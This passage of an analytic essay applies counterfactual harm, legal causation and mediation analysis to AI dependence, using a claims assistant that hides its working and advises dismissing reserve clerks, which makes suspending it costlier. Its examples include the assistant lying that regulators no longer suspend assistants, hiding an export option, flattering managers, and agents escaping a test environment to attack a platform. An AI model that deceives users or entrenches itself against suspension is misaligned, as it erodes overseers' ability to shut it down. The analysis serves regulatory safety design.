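Here ā is the default action, y′ is an outcome it might have produced, and U measures how well off the person is. The sum covers every possible y′, weighted by its probability given everything known about the actual case. Because of the maximum, y′ adds to the harm only if the person would have been better off with it. A mirror-image formula gives the benefit, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals average welfare under the action minus average welfare under the default.

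Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a recovery rate of 80%. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, but treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it. If the allergy is unrelated to natural resistance, these patients are half of the 20% killed, so the expected harm is 0.1. Treatment 2 still matches treatment 1's recovery rate because it saves more of the patients whom the disease would have killed.

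A second example is closer to the claims office. Alice has put $80 into a risky investment and asks an AI assistant to manage it. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment, or make a trade that adds a certain $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the $10. It scales her stake to suit its own aversion to risk, or cancels the investment, because its objective treats losses from the market the same as losses it causes. If it instead penalises harm, with Alice's own investment as the default, it never lowers her expected return, and it takes the $10 if the penalty is strong enough. An assistant that obstructs the insurer's growth to keep enforcement costs down makes the same mistake as one that cancels Alice's investment.

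### Offices that an average hides

For enforcement cost, expected harm is the average of the same charge as before, with the reference policy as the baseline:

max(C(actual) − C(reference), 0)

Suppose an assistant raises the enforcement cost by 60 in half of the offices where it works and lowers it by 60 in the rest, compared with the reference policy. The mean effect is 0, but the expected harm is ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also defines a *harm rate*, the share of individuals who do worse under an action that is better on average. The harm rate can be large when effects vary a lot between people. In this example, half of the offices do worse.

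Whether the regulator should care depends on how suspensions happen. If the regulator suspends the assistant everywhere at once and weighs the total loss, the reductions offset the increases, and the mean of 0 is the right figure. If the worst-hit offices can delay or prevent a suspension, the mean is misleading. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that a small, badly affected group can do this.

Richens and colleagues accommodate both views by subtracting λ times the harm from a person's welfare. With λ = 0, only average welfare matters. With a higher λ, an action's expected benefit must be at least 1 + λ times its expected harm. They applied this to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data, and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90% and the average benefit by only 2%. A claims assistant might offer a similar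 trade-off, since a few lines of explanation on each file take little time and keep the clerks in practice.

Expected harm is harder to measure than an average. Suppose the regulator randomly assigns offices to the actual assistant or to the reference policy, and in both groups half of the offices end the year with a cost of 40 and half with a cost of 100. If the assistant made no difference to any office, the expected harm is 0. If every office ended up with the opposite figure from the one it would have had under the reference policy, the expected harm is 30. The regulator cannot tell from the trial which of these happened, because no office belongs to both groups.

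Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, regard this as a reason to abandon the measure. Even a perfect trial can only put bounds on it, and narrower bounds often depend on assumptions that no experiment can test. Sawant and Stensrud would instead define harm as a fall in average welfare, which a trial measures directly. Richens and colleagues handle the missing data by using the upper bound, here 30. This is safe but can be unfair, because under a budget of 20 the regulator would condemn an assistant that may have changed nothing.

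Giving up the counterfactual also has a drawback. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any objective that scores only circumstances, actions and outcomes, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes that makes it favour an action even though another is at least as good on average and does less harm. Retraining the system on new data does not help, because the objective still leaves out what would have happened otherwise. A developer can still accept the average as the standard, but no choice of score can replace the counterfactual comparison in every setting.

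### A default level of welfare

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) specifies a default level of welfare instead of a default action. An action harms people if it leaves them below that level and some alternative would have caused a better outcome. A waiter in the United States can expect a tip, so a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the same customer merely fails to provide a benefit.

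A companion paper by the same authors, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), turns this into an amount:

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where d is the default level, u the actual welfare and u′ the welfare under the alternative. Suppose the customary tip is $20, but the customer has only $5 and leaves $1. The harm is $4, because $5 was the most the waiter could have received. With $30 in the customer's wallet it would be $19, because the waiter could expect no more than $20.

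The two approaches disagree about the treatments above. Beckers and colleagues object that, if no treatment is the default, a hospital that turns every patient away harms nobody. They set the default at being cured and count all available treatments as alternatives. Treatment 1 then harms the 16% of patients who die but would have survived treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway. Richens and colleagues reply that medical trials usually compare a drug with a placebo. If a drug suits some patients less well than another drug does, doctors would call it "less effective". They would call it harmful only if it did worse than no treatment.

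Beckers and colleagues also object that a default action can never count as harmful. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them and sets off a rare and severe allergic reaction counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues accept this, since no action can be worse than itself, and say that anyone interested in the drug's own dangers should choose another default. That is a fair answer for a researcher, who can repeat the calculation with different defaults, but a regulator who issues a guarantee has to choose one and keep to it.

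In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues use the default-level definition to show what a formal safety specification about harm might contain. They describe the default as the "expected or 'normal'" level of welfare in the situation. They call the definition a starting point and admit that it would be hard to apply in a complex world model.

In the claims office, let D be the highest enforcement cost that the regulator regards as normal. The formula becomes

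attributable cost = max(0, C(actual) − max(D, C(alternative)))

Suppose D is 50. If the alternatives include an idle assistant, C(alternative) is 0 and the attributable cost is 100 − 50 = 50. The alternative no longer affects the result, so the rule only limits total cost. To avoid this, the regulator has to say which alternatives count. A default level therefore sets how much dependence to tolerate, but the regulator still needs a reference policy.

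### Plain service

In the claims office, the obvious candidate for the reference policy is *plain service*. Under this policy, the assistant settles claims as quickly and accurately as the real one, but it shows its working and gives no advice about staff. The comparison starts at deployment, so it includes the advice given in month 3. An assistant that provides plain service has an attributable cost of 0, compared with 30 under the starting-state baseline and 40 under the inaction baseline.

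With this same alternative, the attributable cost came out earlier as 60 or 30, depending on whether the managers would have dismissed the reserve clerks without the advice. Let p be the probability that they would. The cost under plain service is then 70 with probability p and 40 otherwise, so the expected reference cost is

40(1 − p) + 70p = 40 + 30p

and the attributable cost is

100 − (40 + 30p) = 60 − 30p

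The actual cost is higher in both cases, so the formula for expected harm gives the same answer as subtraction. With a budget of 50, the assistant breaks the rule if p is below one third and complies otherwise.

| p | Expected reference cost | Attributable cost | Within a budget of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | No |
| 0.2 | 46 | 54 | No |
| 1/3 | 50 | 50 | Yes, just |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 | Yes |
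| 1 | 70 | 30 | Yes |

The real figure for this office is still 60 or 30. At p = 0.5 the assistant complies on average, but there is an even chance that it added 60. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that the assistant stayed within the budget in this office would need p to be at least 0.95. Nobody knows p exactly, which makes a proof even harder.

The value of p also depends on when the regulator asks. Suppose that in 20 of 100 similar offices the managers would dismiss the reserve clerks without being told to, in another 40 they would do so only because of the assistant's advice, and in the last 40 they would keep the clerks whatever it recommended. A regulator who has seen the dismissals knows that the office is one of the 60 where the clerks are dismissed. In 20 of those 60 the dismissals would have happened anyway, so p is one third and the attributable cost is exactly 50.

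Before deployment, the same regulator would have expected much less. The assistant adds 30 in the first 20 offices, 60 in the next 40, and 10 in the last 40, where only the clerks' skills fade. The average is 34, well within the budget. Richens and colleagues define both the harm expected before acting and the harm given the outcome. Anyone writing a safety rule has to specify which of the two it limits, because an assistant's expected harm could be within the limit even if the harm in one of the offices where the advice worked exceeds it.

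Plain service has a loophole too. Suppose the managers had always meant to dismiss the reserve clerks, and the assistant talks them out of it while still hiding its working. The cost is 50, the reference cost is 70, and the attributable cost is 0, even though the assistant has completely eroded the clerks' skills. A regulator who cares only about the cost of suspension may accept this result, since suspending the assistant is less costly here than it would be under plain service. A regulator who also wants to protect the clerks' skills would need a separate limit on lost skill.

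### What competitors do

A developer might object that nobody sells plain service, and that the fair comparison is with the typical competitor. This comparison is practical because the regulator can observe offices that use competing assistants. It also reflects what the insurer would probably have bought instead.

Suppose the typical competitor hides its working but gives no staffing advice. The clerks' skills then fade under the reference policy as well, and the expected reference cost is 50(1 − p) + 100p = 50 + 50p. The attributable cost is 50 − 50p, which is within the budget for every value of p. If the typical competitor also recommends dismissals, equally persuasively, the attributable cost is 0. The assistant is then no longer at risk of a breach because other companies' products are no better, even though neither the assistant nor the office has changed.

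A reference tied to industry practice also loosens over time. If each year's assistants raise the enforcement cost by 20 compared with the previous year's typical product, every developer stays within a budget of 50. After five years the enforcement cost has risen by 100, though no developer has broken the rule.

Sawant and Stensrud found a related problem in medicine, where "do no harm" usually means doing no worse than the current standard of care. They invented three options for patients with latent tuberculosis:

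- Without treatment, one sixth of the patients die and the rest still have the latent disease.
- Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with an extensively drug-resistant form.
- Weak antibiotics cure one sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form.

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than without treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A hospital that switches treatments whenever at least as many patients would do better as would do worse would therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. Yet at least two thirds of the patients do worse on weak antibiotics than without treatment.

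The paradox depends on counting patients and ignoring how much each one gains or loses. With a fixed measure of welfare, a rule that accepts a switch only if the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm cannot lower average welfare, however often the standard changes. A budget for attributable cost has no such requirement. It allows some increase over the reference at every step, and these increases add up if the reference moves up each time.

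A default level of welfare can also drift if it follows what people are used to. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can stay on a medication that controls a disease without curing it, or have an operation that would probably cure it but might be fatal. If the default is full health, the medication counts as harmful. Once the patient has grown used to the medication, Beckers and colleagues think it reasonable to lower the default to the patient's health while taking it, so the medication no longer counts as harmful. That may be sensible for one patient weighing an operation, but an insurer that has faced an enforcement cost of 100 for several years could use the same reasoning to call 100 normal.

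### How preferences would have changed anyway

The unknown p concerns what the managers would have come to want without the assistant's advice. Researchers have tried to estimate something similar for recommender systems, the software that selects posts or videos for a user. A recommender can increase engagement by shifting people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes comparing such shifts with a set of "safe shifts" that the designer trusts.

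Carroll and colleagues test two references. The simpler one is the user's initial preferences. The other is how preferences would shift naturally, ideally in a user who could access and take in all content. No such user exists, so they substitute a recommender that picks items at random. They then judge the items a user chose both by the preferences the user ended up with and by those the user would have had under each reference.

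In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, measured by users' current preferences, but −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. When the training objective also included the last two scores, they rose to 6.21 and 4.57, while engagement fell by about 30% to 5.28. The simulation was deliberately built to reward manipulation, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real users. But the experiment shows that a designer can train a system against a hypothetical course of preferences that nobody observes.

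Under the initial-preferences version, the regulator would set p from the managers' plans at deployment, to 0 if the plans kept the reserve clerks and to 1 if they didn't. This is easy to document, but it attributes every later change of plan to the assistant, even one caused by a bad year for the insurer. Using natural shifts instead would account for the bad year, but the random recommender has no good equivalent here. An assistant that settled claims at random would be no better a reference than an idle one, because nobody would depend on it. Random staffing advice isn't neutral either, because managers might follow it. The regulator would do better to use plain service as the reference for the assistant's conduct and to estimate the managers' natural plans from offices whose assistants gave no advice.

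### What the insurer would endorse on reflection

Another option is to ask what kind of reliance the insurer would accept if it understood the consequences. If the managers saw the table of costs, they would probably accept that their clerks settle fewer claims, since that is why they bought the assistant. They would have little reason to accept hidden working, because it makes a suspension more expensive without benefiting them.

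The insurer might well endorse the dismissals. Suppose the reserve clerks cost 2 a week, or 104 a year. Once the remaining clerks' skills have faded, dismissing the reserve clerks adds 50 to the cost of a one-week suspension. The insurer therefore saves money unless it expects more than two suspensions a year. A reference policy based on its considered judgement would then include the dismissals, and the attributable cost would be only 30. But the insurer has counted only its own losses. If the assistant turns out to be dangerous, other people also benefit from a regulator's ability to suspend it, and nobody consulted them. These people, the clerks and the policyholders might all judge the dismissals differently.

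Considered judgement is also difficult to observe. After a year with the assistant, the managers know more about its benefits, but it may also have influenced how they think about staffing. Asking them before deployment avoids that influence, but they won't have used the product yet.

A written standard would be easier to check. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company's models should behave, and a regulator could build a reference policy from a developer's own document. The developer could hardly call its published rules unreasonable, but it could rewrite them, so the regulator would have to name a particular version. Someone would also have to translate the document's ordinary language into conduct that a world model can simulate. Even a clear rule against encouraging unhealthy reliance would not settle whether an assistant must show its working on every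 file.

### Who writes the default

Neither definition of harm comes with a method for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner, just as a researcher has to choose the control treatment in a trial. Beckers and colleagues say reasonable people can disagree about the default, and they see making such disagreements explicit as a strength of their definition.

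One of their examples shows that how we judge a system's action can depend on who lists the alternatives. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer says the only other option was to hit the stationary car, which would have been worse. The system gave Bob no warning because it assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to react, and the crash was eight seconds away. Bob says that with a warning he could have avoided both the car and the fence, so he wants the warning included among the options.

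The developer of the claims assistant could make the manufacturer's argument by saying that its product cannot show its working. If the regulator accepts this, the reference policy becomes an assistant that hides its working and gives no advice, and the attributable cost falls from 60 − 30p to 50 − 50p. The developer would have lowered its own charge by building a less transparent product, which is a good reason not to let developers define the reference policy by what their products can do. An insurer is no better placed to define it, because it has an interest in cheap service and bears only part of the cost when a suspension becomes impractical.

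Dalrymple and colleagues say that a safety specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. For the claims office, a public body could write down what counts as plain service, fix that version before any assistant goes into use, and revise it openly on a set date. Developers then couldn't loosen the standard by copying one another.

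A fixed reference policy becomes outdated, though. After five years nobody may sell anything like plain service, and the regulator would have little recent evidence about how an office performs under it. Paying a few insurers to keep using plain service would provide some of that evidence. The share of them that dismissed their reserve clerks would show how often managers do so without the assistant's advice.

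## When a person's decision stands between the system and the cost

Suppose the regulator does find out what the managers would have done, and everyone accepts that the reserve clerks left only because of the assistant's advice. The attributable cost is then 60, which exceeds a budget of 50. The developer can still reply that the assistant dismissed nobody. It gave advice in month 3, and the managers, who could have ignored it, signed the dismissal letters nine months later.

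This reply is a claim about responsibility and doesn't dispute any of the figures. Courts were dealing with similar claims long before anyone built an AI system.

### The but-for test and the intervening act

The encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* explains that many legal systems split causation into two stages. The first usually relies on the *but-for test*, which asks whether the outcome would have occurred without the defendant's action. Subtracting the cost under a reference policy is a quantitative but-for test. Many legal systems also apply the test to the faulty part of the conduct. Someone who sues a negligent driver must show that the negligence caused the injury, not merely that the driver did. This is like comparing the assistant with plain service instead of with no assistant. The test fails when two causes would each have been enough to produce the outcome, as when two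 separate fires reach the same house, but it works for one assistant and one group of managers.

On its own, the but-for test counts far too many things as causes. The managers would not have dismissed anyone if the insurer had never hired them, so hiring them would count as a cause of the dismissals. The second stage therefore decides which contributions matter for responsibility. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law, describes this as an evaluative judgment that often draws on common sense and policy. A defendant can escape responsibility if a new and independent act (*novus actus interveniens*) breaks the chain between the conduct and the harm.

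In the best-known account of such acts, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first person of responsibility, provided that the second intends to exploit the situation the first created and the two are not acting together. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critical study of English criminal cases, describes how the House of Lords adopted this view in *Kennedy (no 2)*. The defendant had supplied a drug to a man who injected himself with it and died. Because the man's decision was voluntary and informed, the Lords held that the defendant had not caused him to inject.

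Glanville Williams, an English criminal lawyer who defended the same doctrine, accepted that people's behaviour has causes that others can study. His claim was only about who should answer for the result. Even if a world model could predict exactly how managers respond to advice, Williams would trace responsibility no further back than the managers. The model's equations can't establish whether he is right. If the regulator wants attribution to stop at a free choice, somebody has to write that into the safety specification.

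In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers reviews psychology experiments and finds good support for Hart and Honoré's idea that people treat voluntary choices and abnormal events as the causes of what follows. This may be why the developer's reply sounds convincing. But the experiments concern how people pick out causes, whereas a regulator has to choose a rule that keeps it feasible to suspend the system.

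### The developer's argument

Put in steps, the reply runs as follows:

1. The managers' decision to dismiss the reserve clerks was free, deliberate and informed.
2. A free, deliberate and informed decision ends attribution to anyone who acted earlier.
3. So the dismissals are not the assistant's doing.

If this is right, the assistant complies. It is still responsible for the decline in the clerks' skills, because no manager decided on that, but the decline accounts for at most 30 however one divides the cost.

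### How much the managers knew

The managers knew whom they were dismissing but may not have known how much the dismissals would cost. Suppose again that the reserve clerks cost 104 a year. If the managers believe the remaining clerks are still in practice, they expect the dismissals to add 30 to the cost of a one-week suspension. The true figure is 50, because the assistant has hidden its working and the remaining clerks' skills have faded as a result.

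If the managers expect three suspensions a year, they weigh a saving of 104 against an apparent loss of 90 and dismiss the clerks. If they had known the loss would be 150, they would have kept the clerks. If they expect only one suspension, dismissal is cheaper on either figure, so their ignorance makes no difference. Hidden working can therefore undermine the first premise even if the assistant never mentioned staffing. The insurer could have discovered the problem by running a drill, and that counts against the insurer, but it had little reason to run one while every file arrived complete.

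For a decision to count as informed, English law may require a person to know even more than its consequences. In *Field*, the defendant encouraged a man who had named him in his will to drink large amounts of whisky, intending it to kill him. The victim knew what he was drinking, but the trial judge told the jury that his decision was informed only if he knew that the drink was meant to cause his death. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021, comparing the victim to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to help. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that the friend's lie makes the swim more dangerous, whereas the defendant's intention did not make the whisky more dangerous.

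The difference matters for advice from an AI system. Suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximise contract renewals, and the assistant recommends that an insurer dismiss its reserve clerks because it is unlikely to cancel without them. The figures in the advice may all be correct. But the insurer's managers would probably have asked for a second opinion if they had known about the training, so under the reasoning in *Field* their decision was uninformed. Few customers know what a developer rewarded during training, so under this standard a customer's decision to follow a system's advice would rarely relieve the system of responsibility.

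Whether a choice was free is no easier to establish. The man who died in *Kennedy* was addicted to the drug, and philosophers commonly use addicts as examples of people who do not act freely. Chatbots raise the same difficulty in a milder form. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that the features that keep people using AI systems work through ordinary human cognition, such as a readiness to believe what fits one's existing views. It cites a comparison in which language models endorsed users' judgments and affirmed their emotions about 45% more often than humans did. Hardly any choice would be free if every influence of this kind made it unfree, but if none did, a developer could exploit them all and leave the responsibility with the user. A rule based on freedom therefore needs a threshold for when influence makes a choice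 unfree, and Hart and Honoré's formula does not supply one.

### Whether a free choice ends attribution

Courts often hold someone responsible for what another person deliberately does. In *Blaue*, a stabbing victim refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds after careful thought, and the court still held her attacker responsible for her death. If a gunman hides behind a hostage and a police officer shoots the hostage, the gunman can be guilty even though the officer fired voluntarily, and carelessly enough for the victim's family to sue.

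According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, the difference may be that the attacker in *Blaue* forced the victim to react in some way, while the supplier in *Kennedy* put no pressure on anyone. This explanation favours the developer, because the managers were under no pressure either and could have ignored the advice.

In *Blaue* and similar cases, courts have said they ask whether the victim's reaction was foreseeable. A developer with records from similar offices could easily foresee the dismissals. But a developer can also foresee that managers will need fewer reserve clerks if the assistant works well. Courts can rely on foreseeability because they apply it to people who have already done something wrong, such as stabbing someone. Settling claims well is not wrong, so applying foreseeability to an AI system also requires some account of which conduct is acceptable.

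The law can also hold a person responsible for what someone else freely chose to do. Anyone who pays for a killing is guilty along with the killer. Williams explained this through separate rules for accomplices, which cover those who aid, abet, counsel or procure a crime. Advising managers to dismiss their staff looks like counselling, but dismissing staff is legal. For these rules to apply, the regulator would first have to declare that making a suspension expensive is a wrong in which an adviser can take part.

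What seems to me decisive against the second premise is the purpose of the rule.

A night watchman hired to keep thieves out cannot excuse an open door by saying the thieves chose to walk through it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* draws on the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Hughes* for the principle that people are responsible only if their conduct created the kind of risk that the prohibition is meant to prevent. A limit on dependence is meant to prevent people from losing the ability to do without a system, and they mostly lose it through their own decisions about what to buy and whom to employ. If no dependence that came about through a free human decision could be attributed to the system, the limit would cover very little.

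### Six ways to influence the same managers

One can reject the premise without counting every decision the assistant influences against it. Suppose that in six offices the assistant shows its working, so the clerks keep their skills and only the dismissals are in dispute. The dismissals raise the enforcement cost from 40 to 70 in each office. The managers of the first five offices would have kept the reserve clerks under plain service.

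The table compares four tests. The last, a manipulation test, counts a decision against the system only if the system deceived or manipulated people into making it and they would otherwise have decided differently.

| What the assistant does | But-for test against plain service | Free, informed choice ends attribution | Foreseeability alone | Manipulation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Falsely says that regulators no longer suspend assistants** | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
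| **Volunteers truthful advice to dismiss the clerks** | Counts | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |
| **Gives the same advice when a manager asks** | Counts | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |
| **Drafts a budget that omits the clerks by default** | Counts | Counts if the managers overlooked it | Counts | Depends on the design |
| **Hides the option to export claims records** | Counts | Counts | Counts | Probably counts |
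| **Simply works well** | Does not count | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |

The tests give the same result for the lie and largely the same result for hiding the export option, which misleads managers into thinking that reserve clerks would have no records to work from during a suspension. Their results differ most for truthful advice. Suppose the assistant tells the managers that dismissing the clerks will save 104 a year and add 30 to the cost of each one-week suspension. The managers then know what matters and can decide for themselves, but the clerks would still have their jobs if the assistant had said nothing.

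Plain service is a flawed reference policy when a manager asks for staffing advice. It never gives such advice, so an assistant can be sure of complying only by refusing to answer. A better reference policy would answer truthfully and include the cost of a suspension. An assistant that did the same would have an attributable cost of 0. The regulator could also use this policy to detect flattery. One manager could ask whether the office really needs its reserve clerks, and another whether it would be reckless to let them go. An assistant that agrees with both is telling managers what they want to hear instead of giving the truthful answer that the reference policy requires.

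Much depends on whether managers went through the default budget line by line, and so made a choice, or signed it unread without deliberating about the clerks. The regulator could randomly vary the default between offices and count the dismissals, which would show how many decisions the default changed but not which ones. *Novus Actus and Beyond* considers a lower standard of proof for failures to act, under which a proven increase in risk could be enough. If the regulator adopted that standard here, it would not need to know what any particular group of managers would have done. But the standard would be unfair to some developers, who would be charged for offices where the default made no difference.

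The last row contains the developer's best argument. An assistant that settles claims quickly and accurately also changes what managers decide, as any good product does. If influence alone were a violation, the best assistants would be the most likely to violate the rule, and developers could comply by making them worse. The regulator therefore needs to look at how the assistant influenced the decision. One way is to ask whether the managers would stand by their decision if they learned exactly how the assistant had affected it. Good service and truthful advice would usually pass this test, and the lie and the hidden export option would fail. The answers are less reliable once the clerks have gone, because managers may defend a decision they can no longer reverse.

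Even a perfect disclosure test would leave part of the safety problem unsolved, because suspending the assistant costs 70 both in the office where it lied and in the office where it worked well.

### The test in the EU AI Act

European law contains a manipulation test much like the one in the table. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans certain AI systems that distort people's decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions from the European Commission's guidelines, all of which must hold:

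- Somebody places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and people make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

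The third condition contains a but-for test, but it also requires that the person's ability to decide be impaired. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) likewise lists both the impaired ability and the changed decision as elements of the ban. Truthful advice about the reserve clerks changes the managers' decision without impairing their ability to make it, so the ban does not apply. The lie about suspensions would meet the condition, but the regulator would still have to show that the extra cost amounts to significant harm.

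For the ban in Article 5(1)(a) to apply, the system must also distort someone's decision. When the assistant hides its working, the clerks' skills fade without anyone deciding that they should. The ban therefore seems not to cover this loss unless the hidden working also misleads the managers about staffing.

### Design and user choice in American courts

American juries have begun to consider whether heavy use of a product is the user's doing or the designer's. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided a case brought by a woman of 20, who blamed a childhood addiction to social media for making her mental health worse. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million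 in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

Her lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay, which they said led to longer and less intentional use. They did so partly because federal law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The focus on design also answered the argument that she chose to watch, because autoplay starts a video without the viewer deciding to watch it. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so the jury could hold the companies liable without denying that her own choices played a part. The verdict is weaker evidence about the claims office, because she was a child when the habit began. Hart and Honoré's view applies to informed adults, and a firm's managers are paid to weigh advice.

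Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta has also agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. A settlement does not decide the causal question. Evidence on that question is hard to obtain because, according to the Centre for Future Generations, platforms tell courts that the published research is inconclusive while withholding the data that could resolve it.

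Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) asks whether the same reasoning applies to generative AI. It assigns some responsibility to users but gives the most important role to developers, who hold the usage data and profit from heavy use. It also notes that appeals to moderation have not been enough with other addictions. This argument is about who is best placed to prevent the harm, so it could justify a duty on developers even where the user's choice was a larger cause.

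Eight American states made a similar case against OpenAI in separate but coordinated suits, which their attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the states' claim that the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show that OpenAI is working to manipulate users and build dependency. The main allegation, however, is that OpenAI deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe. On that theory, the states can accept that people chose to use ChatGPT and argue that the choice was uninformed. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

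Florida had sued first, in June, and a federal judge returned its case to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, the state asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Texas sued in October, alleging that the chatbot is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). All of these cases are at an early stage, and the claim that OpenAI built dependency on purpose remains an allegation.

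OpenAI has used a version of the intervening-act defence in private suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. OpenAI also argues from foreseeability, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

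California's suit of November 2026 leaves less room for that defence, because no user's decision stood between the AI agents and the damage. The suit concerns OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models without proper oversight.

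## Dividing one rise in cost between the system's conduct and human decisions

Dependence on AI usually grows partly through human decisions. In the claims office, the enforcement cost rose from 40 to 100 partly because the clerks lost their skills, which nobody chose, and partly because the managers dismissed the reserve clerks. A regulator who believes that the effects of a free human choice can't be attributed to the assistant has to subtract the managers' part from the increase of 60. A regulator who attributes the whole increase to the assistant may still want to separate the two parts, because they need different remedies. The clerks would stay in practice if the assistant showed its working, while better staffing advice would have kept the reserve clerks in their jobs.

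Statisticians call this kind of division *mediation analysis*. The managers' decision is the *mediator* here, an intermediate variable through which part of an effect passes, and that part is called the *mediated* or *indirect* effect. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose again that the managers acted only because of the advice, so the cost under plain service would have been 40.

### Direct and indirect effects

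In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a conference paper first published in 2001, Pearl (2013) gave definitions that are now in common use. Let x be what the assistant actually did, and let x* be plain service. Z(x) is the decision the managers make when the assistant does x. Y(x, z) is the enforcement cost when the assistant does x and someone makes the managers decide z.

| Effect | Definition | In the claims office |
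|---|---|---|
| **Total** | Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | 100 − 40 = 60 |
| **Controlled direct, clerks kept** | Y(x, kept) − Y(x*, kept) | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| **Controlled direct, clerks dismissed** | Y(x, dismissed) − Y(x*, dismissed) | 100 − 70 = 30 |
| **Natural direct** | Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| **Natural indirect** | Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | 70 − 40 = 30 |

A *controlled* effect is calculated with the mediator fixed at a value the analyst chooses, and a *natural* effect with the mediator at the value it would have had under one of the two kinds of conduct. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. If a patient takes aspirin only when given the drug, and the drug works only alongside aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero, because the patient would have taken no aspirin without the drug. The controlled direct effect with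 aspirin is not zero, which is useful to a doctor who can prescribe both.

Pearl calls the natural version "attributional" because it concerns whether an observed improvement came from the drug itself or from the aspirin that treated patients took. The regulator has the same kind of question about the assistant and the managers. To answer it, the regulator has to imagine odd situations. For the natural indirect effect, the situation is an office where the managers act on advice that the assistant never gave.

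Both natural effects are *path-specific effects*. To compute one, the analyst draws the causal model as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to each thing it affects, and chooses which arrows to count. Variables respond to the assistant's actual conduct along the chosen arrows, and as if it had provided plain service along the others.

### The missing 20

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 40, but the total is 60. They would add up exactly in a linear model, where each cause adds the same amount whatever the others do. In the claims office, lost skill costs more once the reserve clerks have gone. Pearl's theorem for the general case is

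total effect = direct effect − indirect effect of the reverse change

The reverse change starts from the actual office and returns to plain service. If only the managers' decision returns to what it was under plain service, the cost falls from 100 to 50. The reverse indirect effect is then −50, and the total effect is the direct effect minus the reverse indirect effect, or 10 − (−50) = 60. The theorem also holds with "direct" and "indirect" exchanged. If only the clerks' skills return to what they were, the cost falls from 100 to 70, and the total effect is the indirect effect minus the reverse direct effect, or 30 − (−30) = 60. The managers' decision therefore accounts for 50 of the rise in the first calculation and 30 in the second.

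The difference is the *mediated interaction*, for which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula. In the claims office it is

100 − 70 − 50 + 40 = 20

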